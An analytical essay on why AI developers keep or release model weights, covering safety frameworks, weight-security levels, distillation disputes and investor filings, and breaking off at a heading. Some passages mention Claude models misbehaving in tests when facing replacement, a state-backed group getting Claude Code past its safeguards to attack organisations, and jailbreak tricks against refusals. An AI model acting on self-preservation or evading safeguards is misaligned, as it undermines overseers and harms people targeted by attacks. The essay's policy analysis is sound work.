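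Meta may still deploy a high-risk model if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate. For biological weapons, its example is a model that refuses or safely answers at least 80% of dangerous requests on one test, and at least 40% when users try standard tricks to get around its refusals. Meta accepts that an open-weight model needs tougher testing, so before publishing weights it fine-tunes the model on dangerous subjects, much as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

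These rules could give Meta a good reason to close a model. If refusals and monitoring were all that kept a model's risk at moderate, Meta could host it safely but could not safely publish its weights. Meta did not say this was true of Muse Spark in its summary of the model's assessment.

The October release is stronger evidence against this explanation for Muse Spark. Meta announced that Muse Spark Open "met the thresholds our framework requires for release". If a later and presumably stronger version was safe enough to publish in October, the original was probably safe enough in April. The comparison isn't perfect, because Meta had given the open version extra safety training. But an attacker can usually remove refusals by fine-tuning, and that training shouldn't count for much under Meta's own rules. Meta didn't say in the announcement whether the model's risk was moderate before safeguards.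 It put detailed results in a separate model card and promised a full report soon.

SemiAnalysis found that Muse Spark trailed two open-weight models from about the same time, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, on most benchmarks. Publishing its weights would therefore probably have added little to what attackers could already download. It might still have failed Meta's test, which compares a model with a world without general-purpose AI, regardless of what competitors have released. By that standard, Meta could withhold a dangerous model even if everyone could already download a similar one. General benchmarks can also miss unusual strengths in a particular field. Muse Spark beat its competitors on a difficult set of medical questions, though this is far from showing that it could help someone make a weapon.

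The "novel safety concerns" in the 2025 letter don't explain why Meta withheld Muse Spark's weights either. Zuckerberg didn't specify them, but the most obvious candidate is loss of control, which Meta added to its framework in 2026. Meta found that Muse Spark lacked the autonomy needed for this. It also wrote in the framework that loss of control may be about equally likely however a developer deploys a model, even if only its own staff use it. On that view, keeping the weights private offers little protection.

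Danger is a more plausible reason for withholding Muse Wonder. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) described it as a frontier model built on a larger base than the Spark models, and other frontier models of that autumn, such as GPT-6 Astra, were capable hackers. But Wang said that Meta generally withholds its most advanced technology, and he didn't cite a test that Muse Wonder had failed. His rule depends on how the model compares with Meta's other technology, so Meta could publish Muse Wonder once it had something better, even if the model was still just as dangerous. A danger threshold would instead require Meta to keep the weights private until the danger had diminished, for example because defences had improved.

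Outsiders may learn more about these decisions. Zuckerberg promised in August that an independent board would approve Meta's safety criteria for releases and check whether models met them, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg: AI's biggest risk is one entity with too much control* (2026). Until then, the framework had left release decisions to Wang and Meta's director of alignment and risk. Meta's announcement of Muse Spark Open didn't mention the board.

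### Whether Meta's business changed

The other explanation is that the commercial case for openness had weakened. In 2024 Zuckerberg could say that Meta didn't sell access to its models, but on 9 July 2026 Meta began selling access through an API, announced in *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1*. According to *Meta Sparks A Price War*, Zuckerberg presented the low prices as an attack on competitors, whose pricing he called "very extreme". In October Meta sold Muse Wonder through the API and offered a second version, Muse Wonder Full, to subscribers of its coding tool. Publishing the weights would now have undercut Meta's own sales, the harm Zuckerberg had said openness would do to closed developers.

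The dates fit this explanation fairly well. Meta withheld Muse Spark three months before it opened the paid API, but it was already offering the model to selected partners, so it may well have been preparing to sell access. Money is probably not the only reason, though. Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, pointed out that Meta had no cloud business or enterprise sales force, and he thought it made no money directly from either Muse Wonder or Muse Spark Open. Meta can also pay for AI out of its advertising revenue, so it had much less need than OpenAI or Anthropic to earn back its training costs by selling access.

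Meta may have cared more about what its competitors could learn. Zuckerberg had raised this worry with investors in July 2025, when Meta was spending heavily to rebuild its laboratory. But the leading companies would have gained little from Muse Spark's weights. Quartz (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report in which an unnamed Meta executive conceded that the model trailed those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in some respects. Meta might still have wanted to protect new training methods that it planned to use again. It had more to protect with Muse Wonder, because that model brought it to the frontier.

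Competition also helps explain why Meta started publishing weights again. Fortune (2026) reported that Zuckerberg presented American open models as critical to challenging DeepSeek's and Moonshot's, which had come close to matching the best American models. Wang told Bloomberg that he wanted the centre of open-source AI to stay in the United States, and he expected Chinese developers to use Muse Spark Open. Meta could pursue this aim by releasing an older model while withholding the weights of its best one.

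Kitson also linked the release to European law, because the EU's AI Act exempts some open-source models from certain documentation requirements. The exemption probably wasn't decisive, since it doesn't cover models that pose systemic risks, and the commercial restrictions in Meta's licence might disqualify Muse Spark Open anyway.

The business explanation fits Muse Spark better than the danger explanation, mainly because Meta later judged a newer version safe to publish. Both explanations are plausible for Muse Wonder, and both may be true. Meta had announced in advance that it would make exceptions to open release for safety reasons, but the clearest changes in its circumstances when its conduct changed were commercial.

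### Meta's reply to the charge of reversal

In July 2025 a Meta spokesperson told TechCrunch that the company's position on open source was unchanged, that it had never released everything it developed, and that it expected to keep training both open and closed models. Zuckerberg told investors much the same. In the August 2026 essay he wrote that Meta "continues to be strongly supportive of open source". Some critics of the company agree with him that open-source AI matters. Matt Lane, a lawyer at the digital-rights group Fight for the Future, told Fortune (2026) that Zuckerberg was "annoyingly out of touch on his best day" but right on this point.

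The reply is accurate but incomplete. Voicebox and the 2024 podcast show that Meta had always allowed for exceptions, and it published large models again within months of Muse Spark. But Meta changed how it treated its flagship. In 2024 it published its best language model and would have needed a special reason to withhold it, whereas by October 2026 withholding the best model was the general rule, as Wang described it. Zuckerberg also conceded that releases had stopped when he promised to "resume" them.

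Zuckerberg's idea of sharing AI had also changed. In 2024 he thought safety depended on everyone having similar models, and saw open weights as the way to achieve that. In the 2026 essay he still wanted to put superintelligence in everyone's hands, but promised to do so mainly through free and affordable services run by Meta. Sutskever had made a similar distinction in his 2016 email to Musk. A free service lets billions of people use a model but leaves Meta in control of it, which is hard to reconcile with Zuckerberg's warning about concentrated power.

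## Retired models whose weights stay closed

In October 2026 Meta published the weights of a model it had already replaced. OpenAI and Anthropic usually stop offering an old model to customers but keep its weights private, even when anyone can download a better model. If they withheld the weights because the model was dangerous or earned money, that reason should no longer apply at that point.

### How far open models have caught up

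The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. The center's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and about as capable in cybersecurity as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. GLM-5.2 therefore trailed these closed models by about six months overall and four months in cybersecurity.

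CAISI downloaded the weights, ran the model on its own servers and combined the results using item response theory, a method from school testing. The method gives each model an ability score and each task a difficulty score, and the chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability)). On the scale CAISI used for its charts, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If a model has a 50% chance of solving a task, one that scores 400 points higher has about a 91% chance. The overall comparison used 15 benchmarks and 35 models.

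A single score does not show how uneven a model's abilities are. GLM-5.2 answered 91% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly, about the same as Anthropic's newer Opus 4.8. On an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language, which Z.ai could not have trained on, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%. On a test of building attacks from known browser flaws, GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the available points and Opus 4.8 earned 38%. CAISI did not measure whether GLM-5.2 could help someone make a biological weapon. It recorded how often and in how much detail the model answered sensitive biology questions, but not whether the answers were right.

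These gaps matter for the newest closed models. They matter much less for GPT-4, which OpenAI launched almost three years before GPT-5.2.

### Which reasons still apply to GPT-4

OpenAI began replacing GPT-4 with GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 30 April 2025, according to Windows Central's *Sam Altman says GPT-4 "kind of sucks" as OpenAI discontinues its model*. Altman had been disparaging GPT-4 for more than a year. *Sam Altman is over GPT-4* (Morris, 2024) reports that he told the podcaster Lex Fridman, "I think it kind of sucks". He also called it "the dumbest model any of you will ever have to use again".

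Dangerous capability is no longer a good reason to withhold GPT-4. OpenAI's own study found no significant marginal risk from it in biology, and an attacker in 2026 could download a much stronger model. Publishing the weights would let people remove OpenAI's safeguards, but this doesn't change the conclusion much. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 never refused any of ten tasks that involved developing software exploits, even with its refusal training intact.

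The commercial reasons have weakened too. A rival would gain little from distilling GPT-4, because better models are available for free. Releasing GPT-4 would also take few customers from OpenAI's current models. The risk to trade secrets is harder to judge. The weights would reveal GPT-4's size and architecture, which OpenAI withheld in 2023 partly for competitive reasons. Other developers have since published designs for stronger models, so most of those secrets have probably lost their value, but OpenAI may still use some of GPT-4's techniques.

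Memorised data is a more lasting problem. Language models can reproduce some of their training text, which may include copyrighted or personal material, and OpenAI has never disclosed what GPT-4 was trained on. OpenAI can filter a hosted model's output and limit how often people query it, but someone with the weights could search for memorised passages indefinitely, perhaps to support a lawsuit. Better open models don't reduce this risk. It may be the best remaining reason to withhold the weights, though OpenAI does not appear to have given it.

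Releasing an old model also takes staff time to check it, prepare the files and choose a licence. xAI's *Grok 2* download page has 42 files totalling about 500 gigabytes and a few commands for running the model on eight data-centre chips, which suggests that the technical part can be modest. OpenAI might have more work if GPT-4 depends on its private software, but it would do that work only once, whereas hosting a model costs money for as long as it is available.

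OpenAI still hasn't released the weights of GPT-3, an even older model. In 2020, it argued that its models were too large for most people to run. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters take up about 350 gigabytes, less than Grok 2's, and Meta now publishes a model with more than four times as many parameters.

### What OpenAI did with GPT-4 and GPT-4o

The day after OpenAI began removing GPT-4 from ChatGPT, Altman posted a farewell on X. He promised that OpenAI would keep the model's weights on "a special hard drive" and one day give them to historians, as TechRadar's *Goodbye, ChatGPT-4* reported. He did not say which historians would get the weights or when, and he gave no reason for withholding them from everyone else. Scientists trying to repeat experiments that used GPT-4 could also learn a good deal from it.

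GPT-4o had much more devoted users. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then reversed the decision within 24 hours. The backlash plainly surprised Altman and his colleagues, according to *OpenAI's 4o Valentine's breakup* in Sources. OpenAI retired the model in February 2026 despite further protests. A 49-year-old teacher in Texas said she had "cried pretty hard". She transferred the memories of her GPT-4o companion to Anthropic's Claude.

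Some users asked for less than continued access. In *Developer api/concern gpt-4*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, an independent developer accepted that newer systems replace older ones and asked only whether OpenAI would store the old weights, even out of public reach, or delete them. OpenAI seems not to have publicly answered this question for GPT-4o or explained why it would not publish the weights.

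OpenAI could have made a reasonable safety argument for withholding GPT-4o's weights. Some people were strongly attached to the model, and a company that hosts such a model can change how it responds to someone in distress. OpenAI could not do that for users running their own copies. This concern would remain even if every open model were more capable than GPT-4o, because it is about people's relationship with a particular model rather than what an attacker could do with it.

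### Musk's promises to publish old Grok models

Musk has gone further than Altman by stating a general rule. When xAI launched Grok 3 in February 2025, he said the company would generally open-source each version of Grok once its successor was "fully out", according to The Independent. He said xAI would publish Grok 2 once Grok 3 was stable, which he expected within a few months.

| Model | Launch | Musk's promise about the weights | Outcome |
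|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-1 | November 2023 | In March 2024: within a week | Published six days later |
| Grok 2 | August 2024 | In February 2025: probably within a few months | Published in August 2025 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | In August 2025: in about six months | Apparently still closed in December 2026 |

xAI kept the first promise on time, and Grok-1 was not even an old model, since xAI announced Grok-1.5 later that month. But it published only the raw model, not the version trained for conversation that people used in the chatbot, as systems-analysis.ru's *Grok (xAI)* points out.

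xAI released Grok 2's weights about six months after Musk's promise. By then it had launched Grok 3 and Grok 4, so the published model was two generations old. Grok-1 had come with the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, but xAI restricted commercial use of Grok 2 and prohibited using it to train other large models, according to The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model*. These restrictions suggest that xAI still wanted to avoid helping competitors, even with a model it no longer needed. Demand seems to have been small, as xAI's page has shown 7,813 downloads in a month and no outside company hosting the model.

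Grok 3's weights were due for release around February 2026. That month, a user on X asked Musk whether xAI would open the model, and he answered "Yes" (TechBriefly, *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model*, 2026). xAI retired the original Grok 3 from its API on 15 May and redirected requests to Grok 4.3. By December the release was about ten months late, and Musk does not appear to have explained the delay. SpaceX bought xAI in February, which may have changed xAI's priorities, but there is no direct evidence of that.

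Musk's rule has the same weakness as Meta's practice of withholding its best technology. Both depend on whether the company has something newer, not on what the old model can do. The rule is still useful because outsiders can tell when xAI breaks it. Google seems to have no such rule for old Gemini versions, although Hassabis's one-year lag would have covered several of them if he had applied it to Gemini as well as Gemma. Meta published Muse Spark 1.2 but has not said that it will open every model it replaces.

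### Anthropic's preserved weights

Anthropic has explained its treatment of old models in more detail than other developers. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (4 November 2025), it promised to keep the weights of all publicly released models, and of future models that see significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the AI blogger Zvi praised these steps as going beyond anything he had seen at other laboratories, but he also wanted Anthropic to find practical ways to preserve access.

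Anthropic said it retires models because the cost and complexity of serving them rise roughly in proportion to their number. It acknowledged that retirement hurts users who prefer a particular model and researchers who want to study it. It said retirement also calls for caution because some Claude models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement, and because models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally.

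Publishing the weights would help users and researchers, and other people would pay to run the models. Anthropic didn't discuss this option in the post. Its concern for the models' welfare could be a reason not to publish, since anyone with the weights could retrain or use a model in ways Anthropic would consider harmful to it. Anthropic also wrote that keeping the weights avoids "irreversibly closing any doors", and publishing them would be irreversible too.

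So far Anthropic has extended hosted access instead of releasing weights. It retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users of its website, and to others who request it through the API. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic said it would grant those requests liberally, but it did not promise the same for other models. By early December 2026 it had retired every Claude model released before October 2025. In *Model deprecations*, its list of retirement dates, Anthropic says it hopes to make past models "publicly available again" at some point. Given what it did with Opus 3, this probably means hosting them.

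All of those retired models are older than Opus 4.6, which GLM-5.2 roughly matched in cybersecurity. Fear of hacking is therefore a weak reason to withhold their weights. Anthropic has a better argument but did not make it in any of these posts.

### A rule about safeguards

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing severe risks, sorted models into levels, and the early Claude models were at the second, ASL-2. Even at that level, Anthropic committed to enforcing its acceptable use rules. If customers fine-tuned a model, it would also filter the training data and test whether the result was harmless. A participant in an online discussion of the policy argued that nobody knew how to meet these commitments once the weights were widely available, but would have welcomed a developer that released weights and still met them.

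Anthropic could therefore say that it withholds old weights because it promised to supervise how people use its models, and publishing the weights would make that impossible. This justification doesn't require Anthropic to predict which models will prove dangerous. It also covers misuse nobody has thought of yet, and it stops the company from relaxing its standards whenever a competitor releases a comparable model.

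Such a rule, which requires that safeguards be enforceable, keeps even a weak model closed. Claude 1, which Anthropic retired in November 2024, would fail for the same reason as its newest model, because Anthropic could not enforce its rules on a downloaded copy of either. CAISI's findings about GLM-5.2 don't change this, since the rule is not only about what a model can do. Anthropic's conduct is therefore consistent, but the dangers of frontier models cannot by themselves justify keeping Claude 1 private.

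The rule is harder to defend as a way to prevent harm. A scammer who wanted an unsupervised model could already download GLM-5.2 and would gain little from Claude 1. Anthropic wrote these commitments itself, so it could add an exception for models that open ones have clearly surpassed. It could also test a retired Claude without its safeguards, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, which would at least show whether enforcing its rules on that model still protects anyone.

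The strongest reply is that a safety commitment is worth more if a company can't drop it when it becomes inconvenient, and that an exception for old models might encourage weaker ones elsewhere. Another participant in the discussion wanted Anthropic to state in the policy that publishing weights would break its commitments, fearing that open-source projects would copy the policy without noticing the conflict. The answer was that the policy already implied this. An explicit statement would also have given users of retired Claude models a clear explanation of why they can't download them.

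## Theft, distillation and competition as reasons

Anthropic can supervise how people use Claude only as long as nobody steals the weights, and every other developer that keeps its weights private to protect the public has the same problem. A thief could remove a model's safeguards as easily as someone who had downloaded openly released weights. Even without the weights, a rival may copy some of a model's abilities by distillation, which means training its own model on the first model's answers.

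### When private weights protect the public

The security argument for withholding weights assumes that a model has abilities that hostile states, criminals or reckless competitors want and can't get elsewhere. Publishing the weights would give those abilities to all of them. Withholding the weights prevents this only if they can't break into the developer's computers, recruit an employee or reproduce the abilities through distillation. If any of these is easy, withholding mostly restricts people who follow the rules, such as university researchers.

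Weak security doesn't entirely defeat the argument for withholding weights. A government that stole a model would probably keep it secret, so ordinary criminals still couldn't use it. A developer that can stop criminals but not spies can therefore claim that withholding protects the public from criminals, but not that it keeps the model from foreign intelligence services. The strength of the argument depends on which attackers the developer is prepared for.

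Nevo, Karpur and colleagues provided a scale for this in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from RAND, an American research institute. The scale has five security levels, each corresponding to a stronger kind of attacker. The report describes 38 distinct ways to attack a developer, according to a summary of the same name by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

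| Security level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable states | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
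| SL5 | Those states' top-priority operations | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Nevo and his colleagues recommended keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely guarded systems and giving fewer people access. They thought SL5 was not yet achievable and would require government help. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' own laptops, although he expected developers to confine them to data centres.

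Nevo was mainly worried about future models. He told VentureBeat, in *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, that models could plausibly become significant for national security within two years. On that view, developers should build their defences before they have a model that needs them.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 standard

Anthropic did roughly this in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), one level above its earlier models. ASL-3 is for models that could significantly help someone with a basic scientific education to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic said in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it had not established that Opus 4 could do this. But the model had done clearly better than its predecessor on related tests, so Anthropic could not rule it out and applied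 the standard as a precaution.

ASL-3 combines safeguards against misuse by customers, including filters that block help with biological weapons, with protections against theft of the weights. Under ASL-2, Anthropic had defended its weights against opportunistic theft, while ASL-3 is meant to stop "sophisticated non-state attackers", according to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*.

The security measures include requiring two people to authorise sensitive actions, restricting which software can run on employees' computers, and limiting how fast data can leave the company's systems. Because weights are large, the speed limit gives the security team time to notice a theft. A model the size of Grok 2, about 500 gigabytes, would take more than four and a half days to leave through a connection capped at 10 megabits per second. In the public log of changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy,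 Anthropic (2023) also described plans to plant fake model weights as bait for intruders.

The standard covers activists, criminal gangs, terrorist groups, corporate spies, ordinary insiders, and state hacking programmes that attack many targets with known techniques. It excludes states that use new methods to target Anthropic specifically, and a few private groups with comparable resources. Anthropic's policy reserved protection against such states for ASL-4, which the company had concluded Opus 4 did not need.

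On 14 May 2025, eight days before it announced the new protections, Anthropic narrowed the standard in what it called a minor revision to a footnote. The policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for a foreign government. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the safety organisation Redwood Research, disagreed, writing in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes* (2025) that "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute" is not how safety policies are supposed to work. By his reading, ASL-3 no longer required protection against weight theft by employees with any access to systems that process the weights. Because staff at an AI company routinely train and run models, this exemption could cover many of the employees best placed to steal one.

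Greenblatt also suspected that Anthropic had been unable to meet the earlier version. The policy required ASL-3 security as soon as Anthropic could no longer rule out that a model needed it, so if Anthropic wasn't ready, it would have had to delay the release or change the rule. The timing fits his suspicion, but there is no direct evidence that Anthropic had broken the rule, and outsiders had no way to check. He welcomed the new protections and thought other companies' security commitments were worse.

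The change means that Anthropic no longer promised to stop a capable insider, which weakens the claim that private weights are out of a rival's or a foreign government's reach, though it doesn't show that Claude became easier to steal. Critics also argued about who counts as an insider. Anthropic runs Claude in data centres that belong to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so people at those companies may also be able to reach the weights. If "insiders" means only Anthropic's own staff and contractors, the exclusion doesn't cover the cloud companies' employees, and Anthropic would have to be protected against a spy working for one of its suppliers.

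Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 and now publishes a roadmap with detailed safety goals. The 2025 standard is still informative because it specified the attackers so precisely. At the time, Anthropic could reasonably say that withholding Opus 4's weights kept them from terrorists, but it had not promised that this would stop a serious attempt by China's intelligence services to steal them.

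### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind promise

Google DeepMind's equivalent policy, the Frontier Safety Framework, uses RAND's levels directly. The 2025 versions recommend security of about SL2 for a model that could give serious help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for one that could substantially speed up AI research, and SL4 for one that could automate it. These targets are easier to compare than Anthropic's because anyone can look up what each level is meant to stop. SL2 is a modest standard for a model with dangerous knowledge of biology, since it is not designed to withstand a criminal syndicate.

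Google DeepMind added that security at one company does much less for the public if others with similar models don't match it. This is true, since a thief can choose the least protected developer. Withholding weights also does much less if a competitor publishes the weights of an equally capable model, since people can use those instead of stealing Google's.

In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI committed not to deploy a model with a High level of dangerous capability without adequate security controls. A model at the Critical level would need them even during development. OpenAI listed kinds of control, such as limits on access and outside audits, but did not use RAND's security levels, which makes it harder to tell which attackers the company expected to stop.

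OpenAI has also described hosting as a security measure. In a statement that VentureBeat quoted, the company said it offered its most capable models through an API "so the model weights, source code, and other sensitive information remain controlled". OpenAI would want to control its source code even if nobody could do harm with it, so the statement covers both public safety and trade secrets without separating them.

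### Two security incidents in October 2026

In October 2026, researchers at the security start-up Cathedral said their AI agents had broken into Anthropic's business systems in less than 12 hours. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems*, the agents got in through another company's software and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but said it did not expose model weights, source code or conversations. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the risk and breaking the rules of its bug bounty program. Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

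The same month, authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room that executives used. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested*. The engineer pleaded not guilty.

Neither case shows that a developer's weights are easy to steal. A company may guard its weights much more closely than its payroll, and Cathedral's agents don't appear to have reached the systems that hold Claude. But the intrusion shows that a small team could get inside a leading developer quickly, and internal messages can help an attacker plan the next step.

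RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) describes 44 ways to steal the techniques that improve AI systems. A person can pass on some of these techniques in a short conversation or pick them up by glancing at a screen, and limits on outgoing data do nothing to stop this. A hidden recorder is also a good way to steal such ideas, though a poor way to steal weights. A rival that learned enough of a developer's methods could train a similar model without access to the original weights, although it would still have to pay for the computing power.

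### Distillation as a danger and as a loss

A rival can distil a closed model through its API, but the technique works better with the weights. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and these probabilities contain more information than the word it selects. An API usually reveals only the text, or probabilities for a few candidates, and developers often hide the model's full reasoning. Anyone with the weights can see all the probabilities and run unlimited queries without the developer noticing. Keeping weights private therefore makes distillation slower and more expensive but doesn't prevent it.

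In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill Claude through more than 16 million exchanges. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, it attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which might not look unusual for a busy programmer. Earlier that month, OpenAI had told a US congressional committee on China that DeepSeek was still trying to free-ride on the work of American laboratories and was finding ways around OpenAI's restrictions.

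DeepSeek had already answered an earlier version of OpenAI's charge in 2025, when its researchers told reviewers at Nature that they had not trained R1 on reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that the underlying model had learned from web pages, which would have included some AI-generated text. Their answer doesn't address the conduct that the two companies alleged in 2026. Outsiders can't easily settle that dispute, because most of the evidence is account records held by the accusers.

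Anthropic argued that distillation threatens national security because a copied model may have the original's abilities without its safeguards, and that the danger grows if the copier publishes the weights. The argument is plausible for general skills such as programming, which also help hackers. It is less clear for biological weapons, because Claude's filters are meant to block the relevant answers and a rival can't train on answers it never receives. Better general reasoning could still make the copy more useful to someone who has dangerous information from elsewhere.

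The commercial harm is more direct. A copier pays only for a set of answers, so it can charge less than the original developer, which paid for the research and the failed experiments, or give its model away.

Distillation is also an ordinary technique, as Anthropic acknowledged, and developers routinely use it to make small, cheap versions of their own models. Anthropic objected to a competitor doing it with fake accounts and against the terms of service. Critics reply that the leading developers trained their own models on other people's writing, often without permission, and so have little standing to complain. The comparison weakens Anthropic's claim to fair treatment but has little bearing on whether the copies are dangerous. Developers of open-weight models have also tried to prevent copying, through licences such as those for Llama 2 and Grok 2.

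Citing distillation as a reason to keep weights private creates a tension. If distillation gives rivals most of a model's abilities, private weights don't contain those abilities for long, but if it gives them only a little, it is a smaller threat than the accusations suggest. A developer can avoid the contradiction by arguing that distillation takes months and produces an inferior copy, while stolen or published weights give a rival the whole model at once. In that case withholding weights delays rivals, and the developer should explain what the public gains from the delay.

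Hosting does have a clear advantage here. Anthropic could find the accounts and close them because the exchanges took place on its servers. In September 2025, it concluded that a Chinese state-backed group had manipulated its programming tool, Claude Code, to try to break into about 30 organisations. The hackers succeeded in a few cases by getting past Claude's safeguards, without needing to steal its weights, but hosting let Anthropic see the attacks, as it had let OpenAI see state-backed hackers using GPT-4.

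### What Anthropic told investors

The account of that hacking campaign appears again in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October 2026 before selling shares to the public. A prospectus has to describe the main risks to the business. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* that Anthropic's list takes up about 94 pages, and Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that it runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's list.

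According to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic warned investors that third parties had tried to copy, distil or reverse-engineer its models, partly by sending systematic queries through its API. Zhou reports that the company said its products might become less distinctive as a result, competitors might launch cheaper ones, copies might lack its safety controls, and distillation might raise national security concerns. The company also described model weights as valuable targets for state-sponsored spies.

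Two of the four consequences in the prospectus are commercial and two are about safety. The safety ones match Anthropic's public case against distillation in February, but that case was mostly about national security, while the prospectus lists lost business alongside it. This is a mild difference, and some change in emphasis is normal between a public statement and a document for investors.

The prospectus also shows how large Anthropic's commercial interest is. Revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to 虎嗅网's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu. Usage-based payments made up 83% of the 2025 total. Citing a version of the prospectus that became public in September, 陈 (2026) reported for Tencent News in *硅谷最牛兄妹档还在讲着最昂贵的故事，但中国大模型已把价格打到冰点* that many of the largest customers have no long-term contract.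 These customers can switch to another model without breaking an agreement.

Open-weight models gave businesses a reason to consider switching. *maxxing puts OpenAI and Anthropic IPOs at risk* (2026) relayed Fortune's comparison of prices for about 750,000 words of output. Anthropic's Fable cost $50, Moonshot's Kimi K3 $15, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 $4.40 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro about 87 cents. Fable was a stronger model, so the prices are not directly comparable. Still, in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), the head of one company that uses AI said that the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models was "existential" and growing, and that some open-source models were just as good.

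In September 2026, Amazon began offering Kimi K3 through its cloud service, where it also sells Claude. 陈 pointed out that some companies had chosen Claude largely because it was already available in their cloud account, and they could now select a cheaper model there. The average price businesses actually paid for a million tokens (fragments of words) had fallen from $1.15 in March to $0.68, and Anthropic had priced its new Opus 5.5 at 20% less than the previous version.

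If Anthropic published Fable's weights, cloud companies could sell the same model for less. Anthropic has also committed to spending more than $500 billion on computing power over the next decade, which it can't afford without high revenue. Anthropic therefore has a strong commercial reason to keep the weights private, whether or not it ever says so.

Competition may be a somewhat weaker reason to withhold weights than the prices suggest. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, argued that open-weight models were narrowing the gap on benchmarks but couldn't match the way Claude Code was built into large companies' working practices. If that is right, Anthropic could keep many customers even after a rival caught up. It might then lose less by publishing an older model's weights, and its refusal to do so would be harder to explain by sales alone.

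### How much a risk factor shows about motive

Companies list risks in a prospectus partly because shareholders may sue if the share price falls due to a danger it didn't mention. Lawyers therefore tend to include anything that might plausibly matter. A warning that distillation could help cheaper rivals shows that Anthropic considers this a material risk to its revenue. It doesn't show that Anthropic withholds weights for that reason, or how much the risk influenced the decision.

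The same caution applies to the warnings about safety. Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and Nolan reports that it gave misuse for cyberattacks and biology as examples. These passages at least show that Anthropic hadn't dropped its public warnings when addressing investors, who might have preferred not to hear them, though a sceptic could dismiss them as legal protection or even advertising for a powerful product.

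The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*) thought the filing downplayed both the danger and the company's willingness to bear real costs for safety, in order to sound like a normal business. He found that it mentioned existential risk only briefly. This is compatible with Nolan's reading, since a filing can contain an extraordinary warning and still give it little space. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's emphasis changes with its audience more than the list of risks alone would suggest.

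A prospectus is better evidence of facts than of motives, because a company can be liable for misleading investors. Its figures on revenue and contracts are therefore stronger evidence than its warnings. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its shareholders' financial interests against a stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. It could lawfully tell shareholders that it was withholding weights for safety even if publishing them would make more money. But withholding probably makes more money as well, so the decision doesn't show whether the company would put safety or profit first if they conflicted.

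By late October 2026, OpenAI had filed a confidential draft of its equivalent document but had not made it public. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expected the company's share sale in 2027. The closest available comparison is OpenAI's 2024 comment to the US government, in which the company gave both commercial and safety reasons for the GPT-3 decision.

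## Claude Mythos Preview and access limited to chosen organisations

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, but didn't let the general public use it, even through the company's own servers. It offered the model only to organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair security flaws before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic named the effort Project Glasswing, and IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes it as "differential access", which here means giving defenders a capability before attackers get it.

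### The reasons Anthropic gave in April

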